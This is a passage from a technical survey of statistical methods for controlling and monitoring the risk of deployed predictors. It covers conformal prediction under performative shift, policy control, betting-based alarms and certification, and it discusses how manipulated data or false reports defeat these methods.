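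The risk stays within the limit at every step, with a probability that the user chooses. The final risk is also no more than a chosen margin below the limit, so the method doesn't stay too cautious. These guarantees require continuous losses that, for a fixed case, never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. They also require independent draws within each batch and enough data for the chosen margin. Otherwise the method stays at the safest setting.

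Li and colleagues tested it on credit records in which half the applicants had fallen seriously behind on payments. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if that was enough for automatic approval. The test used batches of 2,000 records and set a 30% limit on the share of applicants who were both approved automatically and later delinquent. The final risk was within the limit when τ was large enough, and also for some values of τ below γ.

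The researchers had designed the reaction, so they could check that γ was at most 1.38. A bank would have to estimate γ, and would lose the guarantee if its estimate were too low. The method also extends to CVaR. In a test on the worst 10% of losses, γ was at most 0.205, but τ had to be ten times γ because CVaR magnifies changes in the tail.

The method controls risk at every step, but this can keep it from reaching the best setting, so it does not guarantee low policy regret. With the dealers who switch between $30 and $80, a service that starts with full sets can safely lower its threshold to 0.8. Between 0.5 and 0.8 it would miss every quote, so it never reaches 0.3, which would work. The dealers' sudden switch violates the condition on γ, but a steep but gradual change would create the same barrier.

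### What coverage at equilibrium costs

Repeated retraining ends at a performative equilibrium, a predictor that is the best for the data its own use produces. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) calculates how much data it takes to guarantee coverage at that equilibrium.

L measures the strength of the reaction. When the predictor changes by a distance d, the total variation distance between the old and new data is at most Ld. In one model, the outcome is centred on 0.3 + Lθ, where θ is the current forecast. The equilibrium is 0.3/(1 − L), the same formula as for the dealers, but here the reaction moves the centre of the interval, not its width.

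The reaction magnifies errors. If the user misjudges the constant 0.3 by 0.01, the equilibrium is off by 0.02 at L = 0.5 and by 0.1 at L = 0.9. To offset a tenfold magnification, the user needs an estimate ten times as accurate, which takes about 100 times as much data. Mahrous and Di Pietro call this increase in data, a factor of 1/(1 − L)², the price of performativity. They prove that no method with informative sets can avoid it in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

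When L is 1 or more, no finite amount of data can guarantee, in every such environment, both coverage at equilibrium and prediction sets that exclude at least one label. The proof uses two environments that produce almost the same data under any given predictor, so the user can't tell in time whether nearly every label will end up equal to 1 or to 0. The guarantee for online controllers is consistent with this result because it allows them to issue sets that contain every label.

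One of the paper's two algorithms retrains the predictor on fresh data about log n/log(1/L) times, where n is the total number of observations. It then fixes the predictor and calibrates on a final fresh batch. With n = 10,000, it retrains 14 times at L = 0.5 and 88 times at L = 0.9. In the second case, each batch has only about 112 observations. The algorithm needs L below 1, a finite set of predictors and a condition that prevents very different predictors from performing almost equally well.

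The other algorithm averages the later predictors and comes closer to the theoretical optimum. It requires a smooth, strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum. It also requires L times the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its least to be below 1, so L < 1 alone may not be enough.

In simulations with L from 0 to 0.7, bringing excess misses down to two percentage points took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 observations. That is about 200 observations at L = 0 and 1,290 at L = 0.7, or just over six times as many. The formula 1/(1 − L)² gives an elevenfold increase over the same range because it leaves out the constant 97. It gives a hundredfold increase at L = 0.9, but the simulations did not test values of L that high.

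In a test on credit records with simulated manipulation, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell well below its 90% target as the manipulation grew stronger. The retrained method's coverage stayed close to 90%, but its intervals were much wider at high levels of manipulation.

The correction is for coverage at the equilibrium, which the deployed predictor may not have reached. If the user keeps the final predictor and the data depend only on that predictor, the last calibration batch already guarantees coverage on new data, whatever L is. Mahrous and Di Pietro use this fact in their proof, then subtract up to L times the predictor's distance from equilibrium. A lender who stops retraining may therefore not need the correction. But if sources react to the interval's width, as the dealers do, the final threshold changes the data again.

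### When only the controller's own choices change the data

A controller can change the data by choosing different actions, even when its surroundings don't react. For example, a language model that starts giving longer medical answers will make different mistakes even if the questions and the facts stay the same.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) address this case in *Conformal Policy Control*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. They start with a safe policy, whose average loss is known to be acceptable, and an improved policy, whose risk is unknown. The controller limits how much more likely the improved policy is than the safe one to choose any action, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

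Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 10% of the time and the new policy takes it 60% of the time. With a cap of 2, the risky action gets a weight of 0.2 and the harmless one keeps its weight of 0.4. After rescaling, the controller takes the risky action a third of the time. If the risky action causes harm in 30% of cases, the overall risk of harm is 10%, compared with 3% under the safe policy and 18% under the new one.

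The controller can estimate the expected loss from the safe policy's records by counting each risky action 3.33 times and each harmless one 0.74 times. It adds an allowance for the worst possible next loss, tries larger and larger caps, and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit. The expected loss can still exceed the limit by an amount that depends on how much the cap changes when one past observation is replaced. For losses between 0 and 1, a 10% limit and an average relative change of 2%, the excess is at most 1.8 percentage points.

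The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated design problem modelled on biology. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraint. Control kept violations near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% slightly improved the designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such a loose limit may suit a design search, but these results provide little evidence about settings where each violation is dangerous.

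A limit on expected loss also allows risk to vary between deployments. An average risk of 5% could mean that half of all possible calibration datasets lead to a policy with no risk and the other half to one with a risk of 10%. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) instead aim to keep the deployed policy's risk within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 90%, in each round.

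The method estimates the risk of every policy in a finite list and adds a margin for the largest likely underestimate. The margin has to cover the whole list because choosing the policy that looks best favours those whose risk is underestimated. The method sets the margin using a simulation with random weights, and falls back on a safe policy if none on the list qualifies. However, the proof guarantees the chosen probability only in the limit of many rounds, and it assumes that contexts, such as the patients or questions that arrive, are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

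Guo and colleagues compared their method with conformal policy control and with Feldman and colleagues' rolling risk control on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and safety questions for a language model. Guo and colleagues' method had the lowest risk in all three tests and met its probability target. Rolling risk control guarantees only a long-run average, so it was not designed to pass a test of whether each round is safe. The language-model test used a sequence of policies fixed in advance, so past data did not influence later policies.

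### Which guarantees cover arbitrary data

| Method | Data collection | What may change | Arbitrary sequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic threshold update | Online | Anything, with bounded scores and true reports | Yes |
| Csillag and colleagues | One batch | People's features, in listed ways | No |
| Binny and Dixit | Repeated batches | Other agents' paths, within a sensitivity limit | No |
| Li and colleagues | Repeated batches | Losses, within a sensitivity limit | No |
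| Mahrous and Di Pietro | Repeated batches | Data, in response to the predictor | No |
| Prinster and colleagues | Online or repeated batches | The controller's own policy | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Repeated rounds | The controller's own policy | No |

A user could combine the two kinds of guarantee by choosing the threshold with one of the batch methods and adding Gui and colleagues' override, which issues a full set whenever one more miss would break a long-run limit. This would keep the average within that limit on any data. But each full set lets the dealers quote as far from the forecast as they like, and dealers who remember it may keep doing so after the service returns to its ordinary threshold.

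## Alarms that detect when risk has risen above its limit

A controller can finish a period exactly on target even if its misses were clustered. In the earlier example of recurring crises, each crisis brought 12 hours of uninterrupted misses followed by 108 hours of hits, so the overall miss rate was 10%. The lending service needs to know about those 12 hours while they are happening, and it can't learn this from a long-run average. A separate alarm can use the same record of hits and misses to test whether the current chance of a miss is above a limit.

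### A test built from bets

The alarm starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each round by

1 + λ(e_t − α)

where λ is the size of a bet that the round will be a miss. The user may change λ between rounds, but has to choose it before seeing the result and keep it between 0 and 1/α so that wealth can't become negative. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys this approach, called testing by betting.

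With α = 0.1 and λ = 2, a miss multiplies wealth by 2.8 and a hit multiplies it by 0.8. If the chance of a miss is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 20. If the chance of a miss never exceeds 10%, then by Ville's inequality the alarm sounds with probability at most 5%, however long it runs. If that probability were higher, a bettor who stopped at 20 would end with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

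At a true miss rate of 30%, ten rounds typically contain three misses and seven hits, which multiply wealth by 4.6, so wealth reaches 20 after about 20 rounds.

A bet that suits a large rise in risk can fail to detect a small one. At a miss rate of 15%, betting with λ = 2 typically shrinks wealth to 0.03 after 100 rounds, so the alarm may well never sound. Even with the best bet for that rate, λ = 0.56, the alarm takes about 245 rounds to sound.

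The 5% limit doesn't strictly apply to a working controller. With η = 0.05, the threshold swings even on stable data, and the chance of a miss often rises a few percentage points above 10%. The user can allow for this by setting the alarm's limit at, say, 20% while keeping the controller's target at 10%. With the best bet for detecting a 30% miss rate, it then takes eight misses in a row to trigger the alarm instead of three.

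### Quiet spells and restarts

Wealth shrinks while misses are rare, and it has to recover before the alarm can sound. After 108 hits, wealth is about 3 × 10^−11, and it takes 27 misses in a row to reach 20, so the 12-hour crisis would pass without an alarm. Even an ordinary calm period delays detection. After 1,000 rounds with a 10% miss rate, detecting a jump to 30% typically takes about 660 rounds instead of 20. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) derives a worst-case delay that also grows in proportion to the time before the shift.

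Restarting the test removes most of this delay. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) studies two ways to restart. One resets wealth to 1 whenever it has fallen below 1. The other starts a new test in every round and adds up the wealth of all the tests.

Restarts give more chances for a false alarm, so the guarantee becomes a lower bound on the average time until one occurs. If nothing is wrong, each test has an average wealth of at most 1, and the total after n rounds averages at most n. An alarm set to sound when the total reaches 1,000 therefore runs for at least 1,000 rounds on average before a false alarm, or about six weeks if rounds are hourly. The same bound applies to the version that resets wealth, because its wealth never exceeds this total.

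With the old limit of 20, the bound would be 20 rounds. Raising the limit to 1,000 increases the typical detection time at a 30% miss rate from 20 rounds to about 45. In the recurring crises, the alarm with resets would sound at the seventh miss. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods that control the false-alarm rate instead of the average time to a false alarm often detect changes later.

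Shin and colleagues' bound on false alarms holds even when an adversary watches the data and chooses when the change happens. Their analysis of detection delay usually assumes that later data are independent of the data before the change, so it doesn't cover an adversary who keeps reacting after the change.

One example applies the method to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had been losing badly. With a limit of 1,000 games, the alarm detected an improvement in early 2015, several months after LeBron James rejoined the team.

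### Monitoring data that change in unknown ways

Timans and colleagues test the hypothesis that the expected loss, given the past, stays at or below a limit in every round. They assume that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the true outcome arrives after each decision. They make no assumption about how the data change, and rounds may depend on one another.

One approach is to monitor many fixed thresholds in parallel, with a separate test for each. An alarm removes that threshold from the list of usable ones, and an empty list means the model needs an update. The false-alarm limit holds for each threshold separately, so it doesn't protect a user who keeps switching to whichever threshold still looks good.

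Their bet depends on the average loss, either over all rounds so far or over a recent window. The bet is zero when that average is at or below the limit and grows as the average rises above it. Betting zero keeps wealth from shrinking in quiet periods. The false-alarm proof still holds with a window, as long as the window applies only to the bet and the wealth still includes every round.

The researchers compared this test with a simple alarm that sounds when the average loss exceeds the limit. The limit and the tolerated chance of a false alarm were both 10%. The table shows results from 50 trials with one observation per round.

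| Data | Window | Delay, simple average | Thresholds with too many false alarms, simple average | Delay, betting | Thresholds with too many false alarms, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a growing share of outliers | 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |
| Satellite images over five years | 365 | 137 | 3% | 239 | 0% |
| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | 50 | 146 | 9% | 394 | 0% |

Betting never raised a false alarm in these tests, but its alarms took much longer. In the satellite test, where each round stands for a day, the average delay was about eight months. Delays also varied widely. For the turbine, their standard deviation was 514 rounds, which was more than the average delay.

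After a sudden switch to only outliers, the delay was shorter, at 90 rounds with a window of 50. Most of that delay was probably waiting time, because the researchers allowed no alarms in the first 100 rounds. Using 50 observations per round cut the delay in the first test from 349 rounds to 131, but those 131 rounds contain 6,550 observations.

The proof that the alarm eventually sounds requires the risk to stay above the limit from some point on. An online controller usually ends a run of misses by raising its threshold, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch a short run.

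### When true outcomes are scarce

All these tests require knowing whether each round was a miss. If checking every round is impractical, the user can check a random sample and apply inverse probability weighting, as some controllers do when reports are missing. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) proves that bets remain valid under this weighting.

If the service checks one round in five, detecting a 30% miss rate with the best bet takes about 112 rounds instead of 20. Only about 22 of those rounds are checked, so the alarm is slower but needs hardly any more labels.

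Prediction-powered methods use a second model to guess unchecked outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) corrects those guesses with a small set of true labels. Suppose the guesses put the deployed model's error rate at 8% on 1,000 unchecked cases. On 50 checked cases, they put it at 6%, but the true rate is 10%. The corrected estimate is 8 + (10 − 6) = 12%.

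The correction removes the second model's bias, even if that model is poor, as long as the checked and unchecked cases come from the same distribution in each round. The alarm sounds when a lower bound on the average risk exceeds an upper bound on the original risk plus a tolerance. Methods that use no true labels need hard-to-verify assumptions about the model's calibration.

Zhang and colleagues monitor the average risk since the start. If risk is 10% for 1,000 rounds and then jumps to 30%, that average passes 15% only after another 333 rounds. Even unlimited labels can't shorten this delay. Their test has the same weakness as the controller's long-run average, because low risk in earlier rounds hides a recent increase.

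*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines predicted labels with a test that restarts. In one data stream, this method located an abrupt change in a model's quality, while the version that used only true labels found no change.

That method has to choose which cases to label. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by building an online controller into the alarm. The controller uses the occasional labels to put a prediction set around the unknown loss. The alarm then uses the lowest loss in that set and subtracts an allowance for the chance that the set doesn't contain the true loss.

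With multipliers of 2.8 for a miss and 0.8 for a hit, and a 5% chance of error, the allowance is 0.05 × (2.8 − 0.8) = 0.1, which is subtracted from each multiplier. A case that the set identifies as a miss therefore multiplies wealth by 2.7. If the set allows both results, the case counts as a hit and multiplies wealth by 0.7. In a test on forest-cover data, the researchers picked increasingly hard cases after a certain point, and this alarm detected the rise in risk much sooner than one that used only true labels.

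The formula uses the chance of error in each round, but on arbitrary data an online controller guarantees only the long-run average error rate. An attacker who can time the controller's errors could exploit this difference.

### Certifying a fixed set of policies

*StreamLTT* (Xu and Lu, 2026) tests for evidence that a setting has been safe, whereas an alarm tests for evidence that a setting is unsafe. The paper extends Learn then Test, an earlier method for independent data, to rounds that depend on one another. Before the test, the user fixes a finite list of policies, such as interval widths or alarm thresholds.

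For each policy, they define the average predictable risk. This is the expected loss in each round given everything known before the outcome, averaged over all N rounds. The finite-sample test computes

p = exp(−2N(α − observed loss)²/B²)

if the observed loss is below α, and otherwise p = 1. Here B is the largest possible loss. With 1,000 rounds, a 10% target and a 5% observed miss rate, p is 0.007. If the list has ten policies and the user accepts a 10% chance of certifying any unsafe one, a simple correction requires p to be at most 0.01, so this policy passes. At an observed rate of 7%, p is 0.17 and the policy fails.

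A second version uses the estimated variability of the losses and would give p of about 0.0001 in that last case. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, and it needs accurate estimates of the risk in each round.

Xu and Lu tested both versions on seven forecasting datasets with seven kinds of error each. With a 10% limit on false certification, the riskiest policy that the second version certified had a risk on average 0.9 percentage points below the target, versus 3.0 points for ordinary Learn then Test. The second version certified an unsafe policy in 9.0% of runs overall, but in up to 11.7% for some combinations of data and error. The finite-sample version came within 1.2 points of the target and almost never certified an unsafe policy, so it looks like the better choice when safety matters most.

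The certificate covers only the rounds already observed. An alarm is a sign that the data may have changed since the certificate was issued, which weakens the case for falling back on a certified policy.

### What to do after an alarm

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) lists retraining, collecting more data and human review as possible responses. A controller can also switch to its most cautious setting or stop updating.

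The most cautious setting prevents further misses whether the cause is a crash or an attack, but it also stops new loans. Some systems, such as the robot among pedestrians, have no setting that is immediately safe. Human review can distinguish a crash from an attack, but the service still needs a safe setting until the review is finished.

Freezing the updates, as Kloft and Laskov's false-alarm cap does, helps if someone is manipulating the data, but it gives up the long-run guarantee.

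An attacker can exploit an alarm that freezes the threshold. Suppose 80 calm hours lower the threshold from 0.400 to 0, and the trader then causes seven misses. The alarm with resets goes off and freezes the threshold at about 0.315. From then on, every price more than $31.50 from the forecast is a miss, and the controller never corrects for it. Retraining or recalibrating after an alarm, as drift detectors do, is similarly risky if the attacker also supplies the new data.

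Someone can profit just by triggering the alarm. A new test with a limit of 20 raises the alarm after three misses in a row. If the service responds by closing for a day, a trader can shut it down by moving the price for three hours, which could benefit a rival lender. The 5% limit does not prevent this because the misses are real.

A more gradual response would reduce the incentive. The service could first cut the maximum loan for only the source that caused the misses, and close completely only if a second independent check agrees. Nobody appears to have tested such a policy against an attacker.

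The alarm still limits what an attacker can do unnoticed. Starting from a threshold of 0.400, the trader in the earlier example could cause 14 misses in a row. With the restarting alarm, the trader has to stop after six and wait for 28 hits before the wealth returns to its starting value.

### Which alarms fail when reports are false

A betting alarm that relies on reported misses fails along with the controller. If reporters hide half of all misses, the controller holds the reported rate at 10% while the true rate is 20%. An alarm with a 10% limit then has no reported excess to detect, even after a restart. Invented misses can trigger the alarm without any real loss.

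False labels also make the prediction-powered correction fail. Suppose the second model correctly estimates a 30% error rate on both checked and unchecked cases, but the supplied labels show no errors. The corrected estimate is then 30% + (0% − 30%) = 0%. *StreamLTT* would also certify unsafe policies given false labels, because it treats the recorded losses as true.

Alarms that monitor only a model's inputs and outputs don't depend on these reports. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) tests such alarms on data that include records from a clinical AI scribe, a system that writes medical notes. Because these alarms detect changes in the data rather than in the risk, they can miss a rise in errors when the inputs look the same and can sound when a change is harmless.

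The most direct defence is to run the betting test only on rounds that a trusted party has checked. If one round in five is chosen at random for checking, the calculation above gives a delay of about 112 rounds at a 30% miss rate, regardless of what is reported for the other rounds. The checker must be independent of the reporter, and anyone who can influence the outcome must not know in advance which rounds will be checked.
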